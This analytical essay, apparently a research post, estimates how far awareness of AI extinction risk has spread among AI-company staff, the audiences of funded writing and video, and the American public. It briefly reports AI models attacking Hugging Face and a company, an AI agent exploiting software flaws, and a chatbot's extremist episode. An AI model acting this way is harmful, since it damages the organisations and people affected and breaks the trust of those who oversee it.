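The Google figure is a little too high as a share of DeepMind, because some of the 199 work elsewhere in Google, and it would be far too high as a share of Google as a whole. Trask left out Meta. Its 62 signatories on the first day would be about 2 percent of an AI division of 3,000 people, or 1 percent of a division of 6,000, and some of them work outside AI. LinkedIn headcounts are also rough, since they depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Later signatures make little difference, because the combined share would be only 5.3 percent even if all 1,386 people had worked for the three companies in the table.

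If nobody signed the letter without understanding it, the share of a company's employees who signed is the minimum share who know of the risk it describes. The true share could be higher, because some people who know of the risk may not have signed, so it would be a mistake to conclude that about 5 percent of employees have heard of the problem. At OpenAI, the minimum is 3.3 percent. If everyone there knew of the risk, 3.3 percent of those who knew signed. If only 41 percent knew, which is the share of Gates's interviewees who had heard of alignment in 2022, about 8 percent of those who knew signed. Neither rate would be surprising for an open letter on a political question, so we can't tell from the share who signed which is closer to the truth.

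xAI is a good example of how low the floor can be. Mowshowitz noticed that the company was conspicuously missing from the list, which puts its floor at about zero. Yet Musk has been warning people about AI since 2014, and it's hard to believe that his engineers have never heard why.

People who know about the risk also have many reasons not to sign. Some think the danger is exaggerated, some wanted a stronger letter, and some avoid petitions or never saw this one. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, and well over 4 percent of the best-known people signed.

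The employer's attitude matters too. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic told CNN it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for ways to slow AI, while Meta declined to comment and Google had not yet responded. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Staff probably felt most comfortable signing at Anthropic, whose chief executive had already signed. This could explain much of the fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google, even if awareness was the same at both.

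Speaking up looked much riskier in 2024. That June, The Hill reported on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, who complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns in public. The 2026 letter attracted nearly ninety times as many signatories on its first day. Concern had very likely grown, and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had become public only days before. But the two letters made different requests, and employees risk much less by signing a statement that their boss supports.

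The letter's text does not contain the words "alignment" or "extinction". Mowshowitz wanted the text to be more explicit, but he admires the omission as a tactic because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The number of signatories is therefore a minimum for how many people are aware of the idea that humans may lose control of AI systems, and some of them may not know the field's name for it. Signatories also disagree about the remedy. The Decoder quotes a Google researcher who signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

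### Safety teams and their colleagues

The first day's list also shows that alignment is an official part of the work at all four companies. Google has a vice president for AI safety and alignment, Meta has a director of alignment and risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ people with "alignment" in their titles. Researchers in other departments can hardly avoid the word. But companies also use it for routine work on training chatbots to follow instructions and behave politely, so an engineer could hear it every week without ever coming across the argument about extinction.

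The companies' published alignment research has a similar limitation. It shows that the researchers who wrote it, their reviewers and their managers know the subject, but not how many colleagues read it. A company's list of alignment papers may also understate what its researchers know and worry about, because companies have restricted publication. Transformer reported that DeepMind and OpenAI gave researchers a good deal of freedom to work on alignment and to publish before ChatGPT, but tightened control over what staff could publish or post from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and said that this affected which projects people were willing to start. These reviews presumably also exposed some of OpenAI's lawyers and press officers to safety research.

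Employees' accounts come mostly from people who were already worried. Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, from March 2024, describes some of the employees' private complaints. One employee thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the AGI it expected to build soon. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned.

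Harris's remark can easily mislead because Gladstone did not interview a random sample of employees. Harris called his project a "clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe, and people without such doubts had little reason to seek out Gladstone. His interviews show that some research staff at these companies understood the argument about losing control and took it very seriously in 2024, but not what share of the technical staff they made up.

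Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The departures did not necessarily make the remaining staff less aware of these risks, but they removed some of the people most likely to explain the argument for taking them seriously to a new colleague, at least in its more worrying form.

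Surveys of AI researchers provide little evidence about the staff and leaders of AI companies, since few surveys include many people from industry. In the University College London survey, about the same share of researchers in industry and in universities named existential risk as their main worry, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But "industry" there includes far more than the few companies building the most advanced systems.

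### Sales, support and infrastructure

Employees in "go-to-market" roles, the jobs that bring a product to its customers, are the least studied and may also be among the fastest-growing groups. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a rapid increase in openings for these roles. Openings don't measure how many people hold these jobs, but the trend suggests that a growing share of the workforce has no professional reason to read about alignment. Some of these employees will have heard of it anyway, through company meetings or the news.

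AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, designed a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The results might help answer this question, but none have been published so far. In June 2026 AIWI was still recruiting respondents and promising a report. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for.

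When the results appear, they will probably include a lot about how employees raise concerns but little about whether existential-risk philanthropy reaches them. AIWI asks employees what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how they weigh those concerns and which channels they would use. It does not plan to test whether they know what alignment is. Respondents choose to take part, and employees with complaints have more reason to answer a whistleblowing survey than those who are content. AIWI includes a few trivial questions that only people inside the companies should be able to answer. These should help to screen out impostors, but they don't show whether the respondents are typical employees.

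AIWI has also published a collection of 6 named cases and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other technology companies, which it uses to trace what happened after people spoke up. Some of the cases concern social media or self-driving cars. A doctoral project at the University of Manchester, which deals more directly with ordinary engineers, found that they recognise the ethical risks of AI but that their workplace culture keeps them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this. Ethical risks cover much more than alignment, though, and an engineer who worries about bias in a hiring tool may never have considered whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

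### Where employees learned about it

Even if a good survey found that 90 percent of research staff at the leading AI companies had heard of alignment, it would be unclear whether existential-risk philanthropy had reached people outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities. Many of the staff came from those communities, and others may have learned the word only after they were hired.

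Some signatories of the 2026 letter are clearly in the first group, so their signatures don't show that the field reached outsiders. Lightcone's appeal quotes the safety researchers Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind on the value of writing that appeared on LessWrong or its sister forum. Hubinger said that an explanation published there was a major reason he took up a particular line of alignment research. All three signed the letter. Joe Carlsmith also signed, as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, and the same appeal mentions him as an employee of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

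People also move from AI companies to the funded groups. Kokotajlo went from OpenAI to the AI Futures Project. According to Transformer, the founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, came from the leading companies. Transformer also reported that nearly every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners either in the same office or at a leading company. Because these moves and friendships are so common, it is often hard to decide whether a person belongs with the companies or the funded groups.

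This problem is most acute at Anthropic, which supplied almost half of the first day's signatories and attracts people who already care about safety. Amodei has written that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention such practices to look like a good cultural fit. If Amodei is right, many employees had heard of the risks before they applied, and some may have learned what to say about them to get the job. The company's high signing rate therefore doesn't show that an essay or a video persuaded anyone with no previous interest.

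Other signatories seem to have become worried through their own work. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta and a computer-security specialist at Berkeley, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that recent progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI systems. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, has worked in AI for a decade and wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her in the last few years. They may all have read Bostrom, but they could have reached this conclusion without him. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote of a race towards an "intelligence explosion", a phrase used in the literature on existential risk for decades. Only about 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, too few to reliably estimate how many people belong to each group.

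Employees who learned about alignment at work, however, complicate the critics' case. An account executive at Anthropic who has never heard of LessWrong may know the argument because the company's founders took it seriously, and if Lightcone is right, some of those founders learned it partly from LessWrong. In that case, the ideas spread well beyond the communities where they began, and hiring by the company spread them further than any grant did. Donors can claim some credit if they supported the early writing. To find out how often this happened, a survey would have to ask employees where they first came across the idea and whether that was before or after they took the job.

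## Who reads and watches the funded material

The most popular funded writing and video has drawn audiences in the millions, far too many for most of them to be effective altruists or rationalists. This evidence counts against the critics, at least on exposure. But most of the figures come from the organisations that produced the material, some in fundraising appeals, and they count visits and views instead of people, with very few identifying who was reading or watching.

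### LessWrong and 80,000 Hours

Even LessWrong, the rationalists' own forum, had about 20 million additional unique users between 2017 and 2024, who made about 70 million additional visits to its posts, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. "Additional" presumably means beyond the traffic the forum would have had if it had stayed at its 2017 size.

In web statistics, a unique user is closer to a browser than to a person. Someone who reads at home, at work and on a phone usually counts as three users, and clearing a browser's cookies creates a fourth. Regular readers counted several times can't account for much of LessWrong's 20 million users, since 50,000 regulars who each showed up as 20 users would add up to only one million. LessWrong averaged 3.5 post visits per user, and regular readers probably get through hundreds of posts in seven years, so if the 20 million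 were mostly different people, most of them read one or two posts and left.

The timing also suggests that outsiders were arriving. Many of the forum's metrics peaked in 2023, which Lightcone attributes largely to ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's essay listing the ways AI could be lethal, and his article in *Time*. Traffic then fell.

LessWrong's traffic rose again in 2025, the forum's biggest year so far. In its appeal at the end of that year, Lightcone Infrastructure reported almost twice as many users as in 2024, and about 65 percent more sessions and page views, according to Google Analytics. The average user therefore had about a sixth fewer sessions (1.65/2), as one would expect if most of the new users were casual visitors. Chatbots seem to send the forum hundreds to thousands of people a day. Even 300 a day would be about 110,000 a year, and a person who asks a chatbot about AI and follows a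 link need not have any tie to the rationalists. But some of the extra traffic may come from programs, which can read a website as well as post to it. LessWrong's moderators spent much of 2025 dealing with AI-generated submissions.

Lightcone treats traffic only as a "sign of life". It expects most of the forum's influence to come from a very small number of decision-makers learning something important there, which visitor counts would not show.

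Surveys of readers could show how many belong to either community, but they overrepresent regular readers. Someone who reads one post and leaves is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, so nearly all respondents to a survey posted on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum could be rationalists even if most visitors were not.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that grew out of effective altruism, has paid for marketing to reach readers outside the movement. Visits to its website fell in the second half of 2025, mainly because it spent less on finding newsletter subscribers, according to its *Half-year update*. A fair number of its readers had evidently been arriving through marketing rather than through friends in the movement. It also arranged for Penguin Random House to publish its career guide in May 2026, with two new chapters on AI, so that ordinary bookshops would carry it.

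### *AI 2027* and a bestseller

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might transform the world within a few years. By December it had more than 9 million views, according to Lightcone, which designed the website. Lightcone also estimated that around 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario in articles, videos and social media posts, and said that the US vice-president had read the original.

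The figure of 100 million people is a guess, and Lightcone did not explain how it was reached. The two most popular YouTube videos about the scenario had about 9 million and 4 million views, though a view could last only ten seconds. The other 87 million people would have to come from smaller videos, social media and many hundreds of news stories in over a dozen languages. That is possible, but the true number could easily be several times smaller. Even an audience of 20 million would be almost entirely people outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities.

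Some people also appear in these totals many times. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short videos about AI safety, writes in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) that he listened to a podcast interview with two *AI 2027* authors, read the whole scenario, watched two videos about it, and then cut clips from several more interviews. Each step adds to the count, so an enthusiast like Trazzi is counted several times and an outsider who saw one news story only once.

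Lightcone claims about 30 percent of the credit for the scenario's impact and gives the other 70 percent to the AI Futures Project and the blogger Scott Alexander. That leaves nothing for the journalists and video makers who took the scenario to most of its audience. Some of them would probably have covered another story about AI if this one hadn't existed, and some of their viewers would have heard similar warnings anyway, so the number of people who heard such warnings only because of the scenario must be smaller than its audience.

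The other big publication of 2025 was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to MIRI (2025), the institute where both authors work, the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and appeared on year-end lists from Audible and *The New Yorker*. The *Guardian*, Bloomberg and other mainstream outlets reviewed or discussed it.

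MIRI did not give a sales figure. A place on the list is weaker evidence of outside readers than it sounds, because a nonfiction book can often reach the top ten by selling about ten thousand copies in a week. Pre-orders count towards the first week, and fans of the authors are the most likely to order early, so effective altruists and rationalists could have supplied a large part of those sales. MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, which is consistent with a subsidised attempt to reach new readers but also with modest sales.

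The interviews very likely reached more outsiders than the book did. MIRI says that millions of people have viewed interviews and appearances by the two authors, many of which were presumably on programmes with their own audiences. The people who endorsed the book, including Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, belonged to neither community. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence, and still hoped to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked. It planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help others warn their own audiences, because it had found that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem from sources they already trust.

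Newspapers are another way to reach people who would never visit LessWrong. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that has spent four years trying to inform the public, estimated that it had bought 254 minutes of reading time per dollar through articles in outlets such as *Time*, the *South China Morning Post* and the Dutch paper *NRC*. He assumed that readers spent 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. But he based most of his audience figures on circulation, which includes people who bought the paper but skipped the article, and he acknowledged that the figures may be too high.

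### Counting viewer-minutes

Video leaves better records than print, because YouTube measures how long people watch as well as how often they click. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, used these records to compare channels. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety videos among other projects, and Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants for it. They wanted something like the published calculations of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, which estimates how much good a dollar does in global health. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

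Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the cost in dollars gives a channel's score. The first three terms give the total minutes watched. Where a creator didn't send in the real figure, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33 percent of a video. The other three terms are judgements:

- **Qa, quality of audience:** 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population, and more for someone with influence, money or a suitable career ahead of them. Most values should lie between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a billion.
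- **Qf, fidelity of message:** how well a minute of the video gets an important message across, compared with a minute of the average video by Robert Miles, an early maker of AI safety explainers. If a donor would trade four minutes of the video for one of Miles's, Qf is 1/4.
- **Qm, alignment of message:** from 1, for exactly the message the donor wants to spread, to −1 for its opposite.

Costs include unpaid work, valued at what the creator could earn elsewhere, and Abramovitch subtracts income from advertising and sponsorship.

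One reader of the post applied the method to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. It had 507,000 views, and if the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is 507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. The film won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risks. Using the prize as the cost gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. The reader didn't know whether the prize had covered Shepherd's expenses and time. If the real cost was $40,000, the figure would be 114.

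Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They compare this with paying people the world's average wage to watch, which would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and with YouTube advertisements or a Super Bowl commercial, which would buy about 8. The comparison overstates the channels' advantage because their figure includes quality multipliers and most of the others don't.

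Michael Dickens, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, left out both minutes and quality and simply divided views by cost:

| Channel | What it publishes | Views per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | Short clips, mostly from interviews | 217 |
| AI in Context | Documentaries by 80,000 Hours | 36 |
| AI Species | Explainers by Drew Spartz | 35 |
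| Future of Life Institute podcast | Interviews | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | Interviews | 23 |
| The AI Risk Network | Podcasts | 8 |
| Robert Miles | Explainers | 7 |
| The Inside View | Trazzi's longer interviews | 7 |
| Rational Animations | Animated explainers | 5 |
| Doom Debates | Debates and interviews | 1 |

Rational Animations is near the bottom because it is expensive, even though many people watch it. It told Abramovitch that it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. At 5 views per dollar, that implies roughly 20 million views.

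Several of the underlying numbers are wrong or in dispute. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to the institute's whole channel, which includes popular short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about 1 million views. At the estimated cost of $500,000, that is 2 views per dollar, which moves the podcast from near the top of the table to near the bottom. Trazzi also found that viewers watched only about 12 percent of his most popular podcasts, so the standard assumption of 33 percent may credit long interviews with nearly three times as many minutes as people watched. The watch time of his TikTok clips, by contrast, was about nine times Abramovitch's estimate.

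Some podcasts also pay to promote their episodes. Trazzi suggests checking the likes, and estimates that an episode with 20,000 views and only 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer than it would if people had chosen to watch it. Abramovitch doesn't mind paid views, since the advertising is counted as a cost. Paid views do count as exposure, perhaps to people who would never have found the podcast otherwise, but they don't usefully reach someone who is just waiting to press "skip".

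Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles's channel, but Miles corrected this to 46.4 million, YouTube's own figure. Neither number included his AI videos for Computerphile, a popular computer-science channel. He estimated that people had watched those for about 97 million minutes. If so, two thirds of the time people spent watching Miles was on a channel they followed for computer science rather than for warnings about AI, and counting only his own channel would miss most of the outsiders he reached.

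### Whose minutes count most

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, Rational Animations' audience a weight of 4 and Trazzi's TikTok audience a weight of 2. These weights can rank a small audience of insiders above a much larger audience of outsiders. At a weight of 2, the 4,563,000 minutes that people spent on *Writing Doom* count as about 9.1 million. A podcast whose audience had a weight of 12 would match that with 760,500 minutes, or fewer than 13,000 people listening for an hour each. The film had forty times as many views as that, and the two would score the same even if all the podcast's listeners were alignment researchers and their friends.

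The gap widens when the other two judgements are included. Miles's overall weight was 12 and that of Trazzi's TikTok clips was 0.1, so a minute with Miles counted as much as two hours of clips. Trazzi, who had an obvious interest in the answer, thought his clips deserved a weight of about 1, which would shrink the gap from 120 times to about 12. His TikTok data showed that 61 percent of his viewers were over 35 and more than half lived in rich countries.

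The weight of 12 came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best, and Miles was the first name that came up. Three respondents said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Four were acquaintances in the field, and Abramovitch met most of the others at a local social evening and at Mox, a San Francisco venue where Manifund has considered hosting video makers. He acknowledges that this skewed the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. The weight therefore partly measures how well known Miles is among people already in these circles.

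For a donor who wants to recruit researchers, the weight may still be about right. Abramovitch argues that Miles attracts young people who like difficult technical puzzles, many of them from Computerphile. Such a student may never have heard of effective altruism, so a high weight can go to the outsiders the field most wants. Abramovitch also considered weighting viewers by income, which would have given the average American a weight of about 7, but he and Chen thought that too controversial and not quite what they meant.

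The weighted scores, however, are close to useless for measuring reach outside the two communities, because they do not distinguish a talented outsider from an insider who works at a safety organisation. The raw minutes are a better measure. The comparison also omits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Chen wanted to include because he reaches important people. Abramovitch argued that few of Patel's episodes are about AI safety, and nobody in the poll thought of him as an AI safety YouTuber. That may be why he reaches people who would not subscribe to an AI safety channel.

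Dickens asked how many of the views were "preaching to the converted". He suggested counting only views above a channel's usual number. If a channel normally gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, the extra 90,000 probably come from new people. Abramovitch replied that repeated exposure is useful because people often take one to three years to make a big career change after encountering these ideas. He is probably right about careers, but in making this argument he also accepts that a good part of the watch time may come from people who are already interested. Trazzi has the impression that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, adding up the channels' audiences counts the same people repeatedly.

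### Watching and acting

Other readers objected that viewer-minutes measure how much people watch, not the change donors want. One compared using them to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

Trazzi gives the example of a video that Siliconversations, a little-known YouTube channel, released in May 2025. It urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI that took 17 seconds. The video drew at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI that had 1.4 million views, which would have produced 35,000 emails at the same rate. Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it produced far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video did. He thinks this is because Siliconversations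 spent the whole video asking for emails, while most videos explain the risk and leave a link underneath.

Abramovitch largely agreed about the goal. He wrote that donors really want thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government, and that minutes watched are an imperfect stand-in for these. He defended minutes over views by asking when anyone had ever acted because of a video less than a minute long. Spartz, who runs AI Species, supported him by saying that sponsors and advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips than for long videos, which suggests that they don't expect clips to change what people do. Another commenter doubted that anybody acts on a single video of any length. He thought short clips were useful because they introduce the idea and lead YouTube or TikTok to show the viewer more of the same.

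Abramovitch's defence is plausible, but he has little data to support it, and the emails don't settle the matter either. A loyal audience that already worries about AI will send far more emails per view than an audience of strangers, so the larger video could have done worse on emails partly because it reached more outsiders. To find out, someone would have to ask the people who sent the emails whether they were already worried about AI before they watched.

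### AI in Context

AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, provides the best evidence that funded video can reach strangers. Messinger and Floyd (2025), in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, announced it as a channel about the risks of transformative AI and what people can do about them. The first long video retold *AI 2027*. The second, released in October 2025, was about "MechaHitler", the name that xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself during an episode of extremist posts. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, published the results in December:

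| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The team expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By the time it released its third in 2026, the first had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million, according to 80,000 Hours.

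People watched for a little over nine minutes per view in both cases. The first video's 1.4 million hours of watch time equal 84 million minutes, or about 525 minutes per dollar with no adjustment for quality, compared with about 8 for advertisements. In roughly five months, the video got nearly twice as much watch time as Miles's own channel had in about ten years. Viewers liked it at a rate of about 4 percent, which is normal for a video that people choose to watch but would be strange for one whose views were bought.

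Insiders can account for only a small part of the views. 80,000 Hours announced the first video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, many of whom have probably never been to an effective altruist meeting. If all of them had watched it twice, that would have been about 11 percent of its views. Dickens's test gives the same result, because the channel was new and had no regular audience to subtract.

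The sources of traffic support this too. Only 4 percent of the first video's traffic came from outside YouTube, from places such as group chats and social media. Most of the rest presumably came from YouTube's recommendations and search results. Messinger noticed that the share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose over time. This suggests that the viewers who found it through YouTube were even keener than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. But YouTube recommends videos to people who are likely to watch them, so many of these viewers had probably already shown some interest in AI or technology.

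Personal recommendations seem to have mattered less. Hank Green, a very popular science YouTuber, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice. Messinger saw no clear effect on views, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of Green.

The comments are the best available evidence about the audience. Viewers of the first video complained of fear-mongering and objected that chatbots are just "prediction tools" that could never become superintelligent. Some commenters on the second video thought the channel was too soft on Elon Musk, while others thought it was too hard on him or called the channel "woke". These complaints came from people with little attachment to the field. They were a small minority of viewers, since the first video had about one comment for every 250 views and 97 percent of those who rated it clicked "like". But people who click "like" are also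 self-selected, and they may be responding to the production quality rather than the content.

Messinger admits that the team lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what viewers do. In the discussion of Abramovitch's figures, she wrote that the team was not yet targeting a particular audience and first wanted to learn whether it could make good videos. A commenter who has studied documentaries about factory farming praised the third video, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one.

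Messinger's retrospective also compares an hour of watching with an hour of reading on the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the organisation is looking for and probably pay less attention, but they are more likely to be people who would not otherwise have found 80,000 Hours. She thinks an hour of video could reasonably be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading, so the first video's 1.4 million viewing hours could equal between 467,000 and about 4,700 hours of reading. The cost per equivalent hour would be between about 34 cents and $34. She says even $34 would be towards the cheaper end of what 80,000 Hours considers worth paying in its other programmes.

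## What the general public has heard

Ten million views is a large audience for a video about AI, but most of the more than 260 million adults in the United States have never watched one. National polls include these people too. When pollsters raise the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, a large share of Americans say it worries them, and in some polls a majority do. But few rank it among their main concerns, and hardly any have heard of effective altruism.

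### Whether people have heard of the danger

Pollsters seldom ask whether people have heard that AI might cause extinction. They usually ask how worried people are, which measures awareness only indirectly, because people can form an opinion on the spot about something an interviewer has just mentioned. In *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter warned that people will always answer questions about concepts they know nothing about, but such answers are easily swayed and don't affect how anyone votes. Another largely agreed, but thought the answers still showed how the public would react if AI became a bigger issue.

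The share of people with no opinion is a rough clue to how many have heard that AI might cause human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 13 percent were not sure. Three years later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens the same question, and 18 percent were not sure. That share should have fallen if many more people had learned about the idea and made up their minds.

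Many of those who do have an opinion probably did not get it from the alignment literature. YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central reported that 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while most also thought it would destroy humanity one day, so at least one respondent in ten must have held both views. The two views can be consistent, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still kill everyone if it controlled missiles. But the alignment argument is about systems more capable than their operators, which these respondents did not expect to exist.

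By the autumn of 2026, however, anyone who followed the national news could have heard about the danger from AI. Politico, CBS News, Quinnipiac University and the Associated Press all published polls touching on it within a month. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), reporting the Associated Press poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, wrote that the risk of powerful AI escaping human control had once been "the stuff of science fiction" but was becoming a more pressing concern.

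### How likely people think it is

Four polls from 2026 asked Americans about extinction or something close to it. Quinnipiac ran one with its schools of computing and business and published the results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Public First, a London research firm, conducted Politico's poll, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The magazine The Argument reported its own poll in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and YouGov published the fourth under its own name.

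| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
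| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent of respondents were worried, compared with 45 percent in YouGov's. Part of this 28-point gap arises because about 18 percent of YouGov's sample had no opinion, compared with about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's. Among respondents who gave an opinion, the figures are 74 percent (73/98) for Quinnipiac and 54 percent (45/83) for YouGov, a gap of 20 points. The wording probably explains some of the rest, because it is easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than that it will end the human race.

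The two polls were also taken before and after a summer in which AI agents attacked a company and the head of Anthropic called for slower development. These events may have made people more afraid of extinction. They did not obviously change people's view of AI in general, since 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to Quinnipiac's result in March.

Politico's results are the most dramatic. Taken literally, they mean that about 45 million American adults are almost certain that AI will destroy humanity. But 63 percent of the sample saw at least a moderate risk and only 48 percent wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15 percent saw such a risk and did not support a pause. Some of them may have thought that a pause would not work or that China would ignore it, but others probably had not thought about the question for long. Public First also interviewed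 respondents just as current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone.

"Concern" is also hard to measure. A person who says they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is likely, or only that it would be terrible. In YouGov's survey, 45 percent of all respondents were concerned about the end of the human race, while only 36 percent of employed respondents were concerned that they would lose their job or have their hours or pay reduced because of AI. It's hard to believe that people think extinction is the more likely of the two.

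### When people choose their own worries

The Argument's poll shows the effect of prompting most clearly. When asked directly, 27 percent of voters said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI when asked for their two most important issues. The magazine also reports that 25 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

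Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were apparently hardly more likely than other voters to call it a leading issue. If 27 percent thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI highly, only about 2 percent did both. About 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction (2/27) therefore put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5 percent of other voters (4/73), though rounding makes both figures imprecise. About two thirds of the voters who ranked AI that highly did not expect extinction, so they presumably had jobs or something else in mind.

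A voter might believe in the danger of extinction and still rank the cost of living higher, perhaps because extinction seems far off or because politicians seem unable to prevent it. Asking only about extinction avoids that comparison. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three as the most likely. Only 16 percent chose robots or AI, which came fifth behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent), a pandemic (26 percent) and an asteroid (22 percent), and just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis (15 percent). The order was similar in 2023, when YouGov found that at least four other causes worried more people than AI did.

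Even a list of answers prompts respondents, so an open-ended question is a stricter test. When O'Donovan's team put one to AI researchers, only 3.4 percent wrote about existential risk. Results can also depend heavily on what pollsters put on the list, as the Chapman Survey of American Fears shows. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,221 adults for Chapman University in April 2026. AI entered the top ten fears that year, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the results, but that was also the first year the survey asked specifically about fears of AI. The two AI fears in the top ten were harm to politics (51.9 percent afraid or very afraid) and harm to the economy (49.7 percent).

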